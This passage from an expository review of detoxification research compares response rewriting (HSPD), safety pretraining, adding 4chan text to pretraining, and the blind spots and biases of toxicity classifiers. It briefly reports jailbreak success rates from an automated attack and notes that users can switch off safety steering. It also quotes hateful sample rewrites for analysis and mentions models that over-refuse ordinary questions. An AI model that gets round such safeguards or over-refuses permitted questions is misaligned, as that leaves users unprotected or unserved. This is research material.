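HSPD writes three versions of each text at each of six temperatures. A higher temperature makes unlikely words more likely, so the 18 versions range from cautious to adventurous. The one with the highest score goes into the training data:

$$\text{Score}=\lambda\,(1-\text{toxicity})+(1-\lambda)\,\text{similarity}$$

The toxicity score comes from the classifier Detoxify, which is also used later to evaluate the trained models. Similarity is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the main experiment.

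Here are two invented rewrites of Ben's "Of course you did, you clown. Soak the pan overnight."

| Candidate | Toxicity | Similarity | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Of course you did, silly. Soak the pan overnight." | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| "Soak the pan overnight." | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

At equal weights, the shorter version scores higher, with 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.84. The teasing version scores higher if $\lambda$ is below about 0.44. In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, Park (2026) shows how much the choice of weights can matter with real rewrites. For 30 offensive posts, Park used a score of the same kind to compare a rewrite that changed only the words marked as harmful with one that could change the whole sentence. The narrower edit scored higher for 26 posts with all the weight on similarity, 10 at equal weights, and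 7 with all the weight on reducing toxicity.

Another weakness of the score is that it favours leaving subtly toxic text unchanged when the classifier gives it a low toxicity score. An unchanged copy has a similarity of 1. If the classifier gives the original a toxicity of only 0.1, as it might for a sly remark without rude words, the copy scores 0.95 at equal weights. A completely harmless rewrite would need a similarity above 0.9 to beat it, but in one of the experiments described below, the chosen rewrites had an average similarity of about 0.87.

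### How much less toxic the models became

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned several existing models on 640 rewritten texts. Each model then wrote 25 continuations of every ToxiGen test prompt. As before, toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The covered categories are the four in the training data, and the uncovered one is disability. The last column gives results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

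| Model | Toxicity probability, covered | Toxicity probability, uncovered | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 → 0.18 | 0.40 → 0.19 | 17.53 → 21.45 | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 → 0.16 | 0.55 → 0.18 | 7.46 → 18.42 | 40.9% → 38.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 → 0.16 | 0.84 → 0.19 | 16.67 → 22.87 | 34.1% → 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 → 0.13 | 0.56 → 0.15 | 10.72 → 24.96 | 39.3% → 35.1% |

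These reductions are large and extend to a category that the training texts didn't cover. In a supplementary test on two newer models, the figure for the covered categories fell from 0.55 to 0.20 for Llama 3.1-8B and from 0.39 to 0.20 for Qwen2.5-7B.

In their July 2026 abstract, Shao and colleagues describe the result for GPT2-XL as a fall from 0.42 to 0.18. But 0.42 is the figure for two rival methods, LM-Steer and UNIDETOX. The untreated model's figure was 0.54, so the abstract understates the fall.

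This came with a loss of fluency and variety. LLaMA2-7B's perplexity more than doubled, although the comparison is a little unfair. Perplexity was measured with LLaMA2-7B itself, and a model's own text tends to be predictable to it, so the starting figure was bound to be low. Its continuations also became more repetitive, with the number of different two-word sequences, relative to length, falling from 0.41 to 0.21. The rewritten dataset was no less varied than the original by this measure (0.39 against 0.38). The variety that Jiang and colleagues found in their rewritten 4chan messages therefore doesn't guarantee that a model trained on them will write varied replies.

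GPT2-XL lost one point in exam performance, and Falcon-7B lost 4.2 points, nearly 30% of its margin over guessing. Shao and colleagues describe the effect as negligible, which is reasonable for GPT2-XL but less so for Falcon-7B.

GPT2-XL also wrote more very short continuations. The share with ten tokens or fewer, including empty ones, rose from 4.6% to 9.1% on the covered categories. An empty continuation can't be toxic, but there are too few of these to explain much of the improvement.

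### Which part of the method did the work

The researchers removed parts of HSPD and trained GPT2-XL on the resulting texts to find out what each part contributed. The runs with one or three candidates used a temperature of 0.7.

| Texts used to train GPT2-XL | Covered | Uncovered | Similarity to originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untreated model) | 0.54 | 0.40 | n/a |
| Prompt only | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.845 |
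| Prompt, best of 3 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.866 |
| Prompt and suppression of toxic words | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.847 |
| Prompt and suppression, best of 3 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.869 |
| Full method, best of 18 | 0.18 | 0.19 | n/a |

Prompting alone did little to reduce toxicity. Suppressing toxic words nearly halved the toxicity that remained, while choosing the best of three candidates slightly improved similarity but did not reduce toxicity. The final drop in toxicity, from 0.28 to 0.18, presumably came from choosing among more candidates, generated at a wider range of temperatures.

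Prompting did much better on the larger models. When the researchers trained LLaMA2-7B on texts produced by prompting alone, its toxicity fell from 0.59 to 0.25, while OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B fell to 0.19 and 0.18. The improvement may not be due to model size, because these texts may have been chosen from more candidates than in the GPT2-XL test. On LLaMA2-7B, ordinary contrastive decoding reached 0.15, slightly better than HSPD's 0.16, which was the best result from five ways of measuring the distance between the two models. On Falcon-7B, HSPD clearly beat ordinary contrastive decoding, with 0.13 against 0.20.

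Perplexity on LLaMA2-7B was 17.77 with prompted texts and 18.42 with the full method. Most of the loss of fluency therefore came with fine-tuning on these short, rewritten statements, not with the suppression of toxic words.

The suppression step also became less useful as the rewriter improved. When Qwen2.5-7B replaced Qwen2.5-3B as the rewriter, Shao and colleagues found the step nearly ineffective and slightly harmful to the quality of the text. Jiang and colleagues used a far stronger rewriter with only a prompt. With today's models, a developer could probably do the same without training a toxic helper.

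### The missing controls

The untreated models in these tables had no fine-tuning. Shao and colleagues report no model fine-tuned on the same 640 texts before rewriting, so the results don't show how much toxicity a model learns from the unedited text or how much of that the rewriting prevents. They also report no model fine-tuned on 640 ordinary, harmless texts, so the results don't show whether rewritten hate speech works any better for this purpose than ordinary text.

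Comparing versions of HSPD fills part of the gap. GPT2-XL scored 0.48 after fine-tuning on one set of rewritten texts and 0.26 after fine-tuning on another, so the wording of the texts matters and fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the whole effect.

Fine-tuning a control model on the original data would take far less work than building the rewriter did in *Text Detoxification* or HSPD. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) fine-tuned four models on an instruction dataset and, separately, on several rewritten versions of it, then compared their general abilities. One rewriting method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of following instructions by 8.1 points but lowered the average performance of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Detecting these changes required the models trained on the original data.

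HSPD's test also doesn't match the paper's main argument. Shao and colleagues argue for cleaning data before a model learns from it, so that the model never acquires toxic habits. But all the models in their experiment had already finished pretraining on unedited text, so they didn't test pretraining from scratch on a rewritten corpus. The 640 polite texts repaired a model that had learned to insult people, much like the later-stage methods they criticise.

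### What survives a rewrite

Rewriting tends to preserve both facts and false claims. One 4chan poster wrongly asserted that no left-wing voter in England backed Brexit. Gemini removed the abuse but kept the claim, stating calmly that 49% of English voters lean left and "none of them voted for Brexit". The prompt asked Gemini to preserve true facts but gave no instructions about false ones. In one respect, the rewrite may be worse training data than the original rant, because it looks more like a reliable source.

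Rewriting mostly removes tone. Jiang and colleagues' examples read like minutes of a meeting, even though the model was asked for colloquial language. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can weaken sarcasm, emotional intensity and rhetorical effect, and that they had no human evaluation to measure this. The loss matters for a dialogue model because people joke and tease in conversation. A model that learns only from rewritten text may become dull to talk to, as the evasive versions of BlenderBot did.

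Sometimes the rewrite reverses the meaning. Another 4chan poster accused someone of wanting the country to be swarmed by foreigners, but Gemini's version describes that person as "concerned about immigration", which is roughly the opposite. In one of HSPD's examples, an obscene complaint about how much foreigners annoy the writer becomes "Foreigners just don't bother me".

The most awkward rewrites keep a hostile claim but put it in polite words. HSPD turned an antisemitic sentence about who is in charge into "the Jews have taken control", which removes the slur but keeps the conspiracy theory. A threat to stab a Muslim family became "I just want to intervene harshly", which leaves out the religion and makes the threat vaguer.

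Models trained on such text can reproduce the pattern. Shao and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models a prompt asserting that any woman who sleeps with a trans woman is gay and should admit it. LLaMA2-7B added "that's how I see it", and OPT-6.7B generated an instruction not to pretend otherwise. Both continuations endorse the claim without using a rude word. *Text Detoxification* reports that its own rewriter also handles implicit toxicity poorly. The rewriter's training data contained few examples, and even human annotators can find such toxicity hard to judge.

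### Close edits and free rewrites

Automatic scores on the 671 test sentences in *Text Detoxification* show a tension between removing toxicity and keeping meaning. An older system, DetoxLLM, made 95% of the texts non-toxic, but their average similarity to the originals was only 0.59. Another, YOPO, reached a similarity of 0.89 but made only 82% of them non-toxic. The paper's own method used reinforcement learning to reward both properties at once, and with Llama-3.1-8B it made 96% of the texts non-toxic at a similarity of 0.82.

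Rewrites by people scored 96% and 0.77 on the same test. Similarity scores respond to overlapping wording, and a single changed word can reverse a sentence's meaning, so these results don't show that the model preserves meaning better than people do. In one of Park's examples, someone criticises a "dumb comment" and tells its writer to think before speaking. The narrow edit changed the criticism to "That was a thoughtful comment" and left the rest unchanged.

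Park asked 31 people to compare narrow and free rewrites of 60 texts. The free rewrite got the most votes for 39 texts and the narrow one for 15. The most common reason people gave for choosing the free rewrite was that the narrow one left too much harm. For example, one narrow rewrite deleted the swear word from an insult but left "You're a waste of space", while the free rewrite was "You don't seem to be contributing much right now". The most common reason for choosing the narrow rewrite was that the free one had changed too much.

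The quality of the rewrites also depends on the model. In *AraDetox* (2026), people judged Arabic posts rewritten by GPT and Gemini models. Both families removed the offence and largely kept the meaning. Gemini's rewrites were more conservative, while GPT's more often added content that wasn't in the original. Such additions may be harmless in a single post, but across a training dataset, the dialogue model learns partly from opinions that the rewriting model added.

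Faithful rewrites may not make the best training data if the only aim is lower toxicity. Zhang and colleagues compared training on a model's own rewrites with training on ParaDetox, a collection of close edits by crowdworkers. The ParaDetox edits were much more faithful, with an average similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.79 for the model's rewrites. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave toxic continuations 27.8% of the time after training on ParaDetox and 20.0% after training on its own rewrites.

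Those two runs differed in more than how faithful the rewrites were. The model's own rewrites were based on prompts from the same source as the test prompts, and the researchers trained on them for two passes instead of one, with a learning rate ten times higher. A fair comparison would use the same training for close and free rewrites of the same texts.

Zhang and colleagues prompted the model to focus on growth and potential instead of criticism. In one of the prompt's examples, "That idea is dumb and won't work" becomes a suggestion that the idea "might need some refinement to be more effective". The rewrite removes both the insult and the judgement that the idea won't work. A chatbot trained on many such pairs might become reluctant to tell users that a plan will fail, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test for this.

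A developer could rewrite texts like Ben's answer, where the insult is separate from the advice, and replace texts whose whole message is hostile. None of these experiments combined the two methods.

### The cost of rewriting

Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting a dataset takes, at worst, about a third of the computation needed to train a model on it, because training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. The estimate assumes that the rewriter is the same size as the model being trained. A rewriter ten times larger would use about three times as much computation as the training run. The rewriter also has to process the original text and the instructions as well as its own output. However, the developer only has to rewrite the dataset once and can reuse it for many models.

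HSPD needs more computation per text, because it generates 18 versions and runs two models for each. Zhang and colleagues' method, which generates text, checks it and rewrites it where necessary, took 6.5 hours to process 3,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At that rate, 100,000 prompts would take about nine days. A developer can reduce the computation by running a fast classifier first and rewriting only the texts it flags, but then any toxic texts it misses go into training unedited, as happened in Galway and in Optimus.

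Jiang and colleagues avoided that problem by giving every pair to Gemini, but this takes more computation and may alter harmless text. In their tests on private information, Gemini changed 99% of the items it should have changed, with a precision of 80%, so it also rewrote some ordinary numbers that only looked like personal data. A commercial detection service caught 53% of the items, with a precision of 52%. The researchers also fine-tuned the small Flash 8B on 10,000 examples of this task, after which it beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on both measures. A small model trained to rewrite toxic messages might similarly reduce the computation needed, but they tested this approach only on private information.

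## Whether toxic text should be edited out of pretraining

Editing replies before fine-tuning doesn't change what the base model learned in pretraining, which may include a lot of toxic language. When Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2 harmless prompts and drew 25 continuations for each, 48% of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Toxic language can come from books as well as web text. GPT-1, which OpenAI pretrained on books that contained a good deal of toxic language, needed fewer attempts than GPT-2 to produce something toxic without any prompt.

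Further training on clean text only partly removes a model's toxicity. Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on non-toxic web documents, then sampled 25 continuations of each prompt. The chance that at least one was toxic fell from 48% to 23% for harmless prompts and from 88% to 59% for toxic ones.

The obvious alternative is to clean the pretraining text itself, but two controlled experiments seem to give conflicting evidence on whether this is a good idea. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, made a model safer by rewriting the harmful parts of its pretraining text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added raw 4chan posts to the pretraining text and got a model that was easier to detoxify.

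### Safety Pretraining: explaining harmful text

Maini and colleagues scored the pretraining data of SmolLM2, a family of small open models, for harm on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of web pages, and the researchers used these scores to train a small classifier. They then ran the classifier and a language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, on the whole dataset and kept the higher of the two scores, because they preferred false alarms to missed harm. LLaMA 3.1-8B was unsuitable because it rated harmless text as harmful. For example, it gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation.

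They left pages with a score of 0 alone and treated the others according to their scores:

- For scores 1 to 3, LLaMA 3.1-8B rewrote the page to keep the information and explain what was harmful about it, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lessons.
- For scores 4 and 5, it wrote dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses, gives the reason and, where possible, suggests an alternative.
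- It then turned these dialogues into "moral education", articles that discuss the ethics of the same subject.

One rewrite turns a web page with a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Unlike the rewriting methods for fine-tuning data, this method adds an explanation that the original lacked. The rewritten web pages came to about 100 billion tokens.

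The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and gave them all the same fine-tuning on chat and refusals. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. The table shows the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the model complied with) after this last step. Each row from the third onwards adds one ingredient to the row above.

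| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unedited text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus harm markers and a safety search | about 8% |

The models had looked about equally safe before they were fine-tuned on maths problems. The fine-tuning nearly quadrupled the rate for the model pretrained on unedited text.

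Filtering alone did slightly worse than no filtering. The five-point gap between the two pretraining runs could be partly chance, so it is weak evidence that filtering does harm, but it gives no reason to think filtering helps. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the rate by ten points. The refusal dialogues lowered it further, which is less surprising because they are examples of the responses that score well on the test.

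The last row also includes a change to how the model generates text. The researchers scattered a special marker through the harmful passages in the pretraining data, at 5% of positions, and the model learned to predict the marker near harmful text. During generation, a search procedure called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations, checks how likely the marker is to come next in each, and discards the half where it is most likely. Anyone who has the model can switch SafeBeam off, so 20.0% is the fairer figure for edited data alone. Introducing the marker only in fine-tuning worked much less well, and the rate was about 30% after the maths problems.

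Maini and colleagues' own benchmarks don't confirm their claim that rewriting preserves knowledge that filtering would throw away. The average score on nine tests of general ability was 42.8% with unedited text, 42.7% with filtering and 43.5% with rewritten pages. On TriviaQA, the test that depends most directly on remembered facts, the model trained on rewritten pages did worst, scoring 33.0% compared with 35.2% for unedited text and 34.6% for filtering. The differences are small, so the safe conclusion is that none of these treatments did much damage.

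The method takes a lot of computation for such a small model. Scoring a token with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 times as much computation as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on it, even though running a model takes less computation than training one of the same size. This matters less for a developer who trains a much larger model or reuses an existing dataset, such as the one Maini and colleagues have published.

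### When Bad Data Leads to Good Models: adding 4chan

Li and colleagues at Harvard trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, mixed with text from 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 constant and varied the 4chan text from 0% to 25% of the total, in steps of five percentage points. The datasets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained two models on each.

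Their reasoning starts from how a language model represents concepts. Inside the model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, called activations, and a concept such as toxicity can correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other:

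$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\lvert v_i\cdot v_j\rvert$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. Suppose the directions for toxicity and for heated argument have an overlap of 0.8. Pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also pushes them 8 units away from heated argument, and the model loses some of its ability to argue.

In a toy model that had to learn twelve patterns in four dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data had the most entangled directions. As the researchers added examples of these patterns, their entanglement fell towards that of the other patterns, about 0.8. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text should have a direction for toxicity that is poorly separated from its other directions.

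To look for this in Olmo-1B, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that try to tell toxic from harmless text using only the activations of one part of the model. Probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan data were more accurate than those on the clean model, by about one percentage point on average, and more of them were highly accurate. The model trained with 4chan data therefore separates toxic from harmless text slightly better, but this doesn't show that toxicity overlaps less with other concepts, because the researchers measured entanglement only in the toy model.

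The more important test was whether training on 4chan text made the models easier to detoxify. The methods were a prompt asking for respectful language, supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data, DPO on general preference data, and inference-time intervention, or steering. Steering shifts the model's activations away from toxicity as it writes, at the 30 places where probes detect toxicity best. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100, using 3,000 prompts from each of ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. In each cell below, the first figure is for the model trained on clean data and the second is for the one trained with 10% 4chan data. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

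| Treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
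| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, but after every treatment it was less toxic than the clean model.

The size of the benefit depends on the detoxification method. Strong steering gave impressive results but damaged the 4chan model's ordinary writing, raising its perplexity from about 14 to 25. It is fairer to compare the models at similar loss. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model is still clearly less toxic, scoring 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, against 19.8 at 2.88 for the clean model. On RealToxicityPrompts the two are nearly equal, with the 4chan model scoring 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model 13.3 at 2.88. DPO gave the 4chan model a large advantage on both tests with almost no extra loss.

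With supervised fine-tuning, the method response editing mainly relies on, the advantage was only about two points. But Li and colleagues used general instruction data, and fine-tuning on safe replies to hostile messages might have made better use of what the model had learned about toxicity.

Adding more 4chan text stopped reducing toxicity once it made up around 10% of the training data. With steering, toxicity was lowest at that share and then rose, though it stayed below the clean model's level. With DPO, the ToxiGen score was 33.9 at 5%, 27.5 at 10%, 26.9 at 15% and 29.3 at 20%. Li and colleagues don't recommend 10% as a general rule, and a developer would have to find the best share by experiment. Their clean model was also trained on text that had already been filtered, so the results show the effect of adding concentrated abuse to filtered text, not of leaving an ordinary web crawl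 unfiltered.

### Do the two experiments conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the researchers measuring different things. Perspective scores the wording of a text, while the attack success rate counts harmful requests that the model carries out. Calm instructions for stalking someone would probably get a low score from Perspective but count as a failure in *Safety Pretraining*. A refusal that insulted the user would get a high score from Perspective but not count as a failure.

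Li and colleagues ran one test on harmful requests, using an automated attack that searches for prompts that bypass a model's defences. The attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests with the clean model and 82% with the model trained on 10% 4chan data. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. A 7.5-point difference between two samples of 200 would arise by chance about one time in eight, so it's only weak evidence that toxic data helps with harmful requests too.

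The two studies also tested their models at different stages after pretraining. Li and colleagues measured toxicity straight after detoxifying their models, while Maini and colleagues trained theirs to be safe, fine-tuned them on maths problems and then tested how safe they still were. Nobody has shown that the 4chan model's advantage would survive that kind of fine-tuning. If a developer publishes the 4chan model, users can also turn off the steering, which leaves them with the more toxic model in the first row of the table.

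The two experiments roughly agree on filtering. In both, the model trained only on clean text responded less well to later safety training than the one also trained on harmful text. As an alternative to filtering, Li and colleagues trained the model on the abusive text unchanged, while Maini and colleagues mostly replaced it with text about why it was harmful. But the safest model in *Safety Pretraining* was also trained on the harmful passages, with markers in them.

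A direct comparison would need one web corpus in four versions: untouched, filtered, rewritten with explanations, and enriched with toxic text. Researchers would train a model on each version, give every model the same DPO and the same harmless fine-tuning, and then measure toxic wording and compliance. So far, the results support explaining harmful text over deleting it, but they don't show whether explained text works better than raw text.

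### Does a model have to know toxicity to avoid it?

Both groups explain their results similarly. To avoid insulting people, a model has to tell insults from harmless remarks, which it can learn only from examples. If a filter removes those examples, later safety training has little to build on. Xu and colleagues had a similar worry about BlenderBot in 2020, and *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) still cites them for it.

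There is good evidence that models need to train on toxic text to get better at recognising it. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) took a nearly finished OLMo 1B, whose developers had filtered its data for toxicity, and continued its pretraining on 4 billion tokens. About 5% of these tokens came from Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter. Training on only the harmless sentences from these documents didn't make the model any better at recognising toxicity. Training on all the sentences, including the harmful ones, did, but the model also wrote more toxic text.

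However, a model can read toxic text without learning to write it. Wang and colleagues marked each token as risky ($l_i=1$) or not ($l_i=0$) and, in one version of their method, used the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i (1-l_i)\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

A risky token adds nothing to the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict it. The token stays in the context, though, so the model still learns to use it when predicting the harmless words that follow. If someone writes "You clown" and the next person answers "No need for that", the model learns to produce the answer but not the insult. Response editing similarly keeps a toxic context and trains the model only on a safe reply.

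This model recognised toxicity better than the one trained to imitate everything, and its writing was only slightly more toxic than the original model's. Both advantages survived instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues measured recognition with probes, so they didn't test whether the model would handle abusive users better.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) goes further in suppressing toxic text by estimating which tokens in the training data contribute most to a model's toxicity and reducing their effect during pretraining or fine-tuning. Its models were up to 10 times less toxic than untreated ones, and up to three times less toxic than models treated with methods such as DPO. A model can therefore score low on toxicity without learning to imitate abuse.

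Filtering also works well for some other kinds of content. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models lacked knowledge of these threats, and further training on 300 million tokens of such text didn't fully restore it. But when O'Brien and colleagues tested a filtered model from *Safety Pretraining*, it was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

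O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensities. A technical procedure consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and a model that never sees them can't easily work them out. But an insult takes no special knowledge, so a model that has learned the word "clown" from pages about circuses knows enough to call Anna a clown.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that removing a subject from pretraining can make it easier to teach a model to refuse questions about that subject. They filtered medical text out of the pretraining data, then trained the models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained without individual medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions.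 Removing whole documents instead produced a model that refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

The proposed explanation for why token filtering works also shows why it may not carry over to toxicity. The model only has to detect words in a question that were rare or absent in its training data. Toxic remarks mostly consist of common words, so the model can't identify them this way. The filtered models were also bad at telling one medical field from another. A chatbot has to make distinctions at least that fine, such as between a user who is insulting it and one who is quoting an insult to ask for advice.

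### When to start, and how much to edit

Five of the *Safety Pretraining* researchers also worked on *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, January 2026). The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining, then added the rewritten pages and refusals for the rest. With ordinary generation and before any fine-tuning, the models given these additions from the 20% or 60% point were the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on maths problems, the model given them from the 20% point was the safest.

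The other models had all practised refusing harmful requests during pretraining, so the experiment shows that safe text alone is worse than safe text plus these safety lessons. It doesn't confirm that filtering backfires, because no model was trained on unedited text. The models that switched later also had fewer safety lessons, so it is hard to separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

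Sam and colleagues also used probes, and found that safe and harmful text were easiest to tell apart inside the models that had the safety lessons from the start, especially with the harm markers. These models were the safest with SafeBeam, which relies on the model's ability to recognise harmful text, but not with ordinary generation. A clearer internal representation of harm therefore doesn't always make a model easier to control. Li and colleagues found the same pattern. The 4chan data helped steering, which acts directly on the toxicity direction, far more than it helped supervised fine-tuning. A model's ability to recognise toxicity seems to help most when the safety method uses it directly.

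A developer may not need to edit the whole corpus. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), safety-related text appeared only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. Later DPO weakened the model's refusals less than it did when those tokens were ordinary web text, by 7.2 points instead of 11.8 on one benchmark and 35.7 instead of 51.2 on another. A single pass through 219 million tokens of safety text gave nearly the same protection.

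Developers could also save computation by doing safety pretraining once, on a small model. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) also finds that the safety-pretrained model stays safer than an ordinary one after fine-tuning on maths, and proposes using it as a teacher for larger models that had ordinary pretraining. This would suit developers of dialogue models, who usually start from someone else's base model and can't choose its pretraining data.

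Developers who control pretraining still tend to filter the data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual and other unsuitable content from the pretraining text, then training a separate version of the model for safety, whose behaviour the final model learns to copy. The experiments on toxicity and harmful requests give little reason to expect the filtering to help much. However, they used models with under 2 billion parameters, and nobody has published the same comparison for a model of the size people now use.

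## Toxicity classifiers: what they miss and whom they misjudge

Developers usually use a classifier to choose which replies or pretraining text to edit, and often use one to evaluate the trained model too. Many studies so far have used Perspective API for at least one of these tasks. Google's Jigsaw unit launched it in 2017 and has always offered it for free. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 223 papers that use it, including 29 that use it to filter pretraining data and 61 that use it to evaluate language models.

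The service is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw will close it on 31 December and won't help users move to another one, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### What the score means

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) treats Perspective's score as the probability that a text is toxic, as Gehman and colleagues do. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on data that was half toxic and half harmless, a mix that real data rarely has.

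Suppose that in Jigsaw's balanced data, where half the texts are toxic, 9 out of 10 texts with a score of 0.9 are toxic, which is odds of 9 to 1. In a dataset where only 5% of texts are toxic, the odds before scoring are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. If the texts otherwise resemble Jigsaw's, a score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of about 32%. About two-thirds of the texts a developer replaces at that score would be harmless.

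Researchers usually count a text as toxic from a score of 0.5, though some use 0.7, and many papers don't report the cut-off. The choice can greatly change how much a classifier catches. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested Perspective and four other commercial services in 2024. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements from ToxiGen and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. But a random hateful statement scored higher than a random harmless one 83% of the time, so a lower cut-off would have caught many more hateful statements, with more false alarms.

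### What classifiers miss

Perspective scores a text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what, so it missed nearly all of DiaSafety's unsafe replies. A developer can paste the context in front of the reply, but Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of its input. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues say its documentation doesn't mention this limit. If the context is a long message, the reply might not affect the score at all.

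Whether a message is harmful can also depend on who sent it. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats", which a 13-year-old could receive from an older brother planning a surprise present or from an adult stranger who is grooming the child.

Classifiers struggle with implicit hate even when context doesn't matter. Perspective missed 55% of the hateful texts in a dataset of implicit hate written by real people, so its misses aren't limited to ToxiGen, which is partly machine-written. It missed only 21% in Civil Comments, where the comments are longer and more openly abusive. Editing training data based on Perspective's flags would therefore remove a much larger share of open abuse than of implicit hate.

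People also keep coining slurs and code words, so Jigsaw had good reason to retrain its model from time to time. A classifier that never changes gives repeatable scores but will recognise fewer and fewer of the insults in use. Tests also go out of date. HateCheck, a widely used test suite, dates from 2021 and its versions in other languages from 2022, so good results on them don't show whether a classifier recognises newer slang.

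Toxicity classifiers can also underrate or overrate toxicity in languages other than English. Perspective supports 18 languages, according to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective overrates the toxicity of German. A developer who used one cut-off for every language would leave Hindi insults in the training data and replace harmless German replies.

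### Whom they misjudge

The best-known false alarms concern African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on several popular datasets and found that the classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. Part of the error came from the people who had labelled the data. Labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was in.

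Words that name a minority cause similar errors. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Abusive comments mention gay people so often that the classifier had learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse.

Two studies from 2021 showed that language models can inherit these errors. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified GPT-2 in four ways and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. One method, which steers the model away from toxicity as it writes, doubled perplexity on tweets in white-aligned English but quadrupled it on tweets that mention minorities. Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations with those of plain GPT-2. All the detoxified models did worse when the prompt was in African American English, especially at staying on topic.

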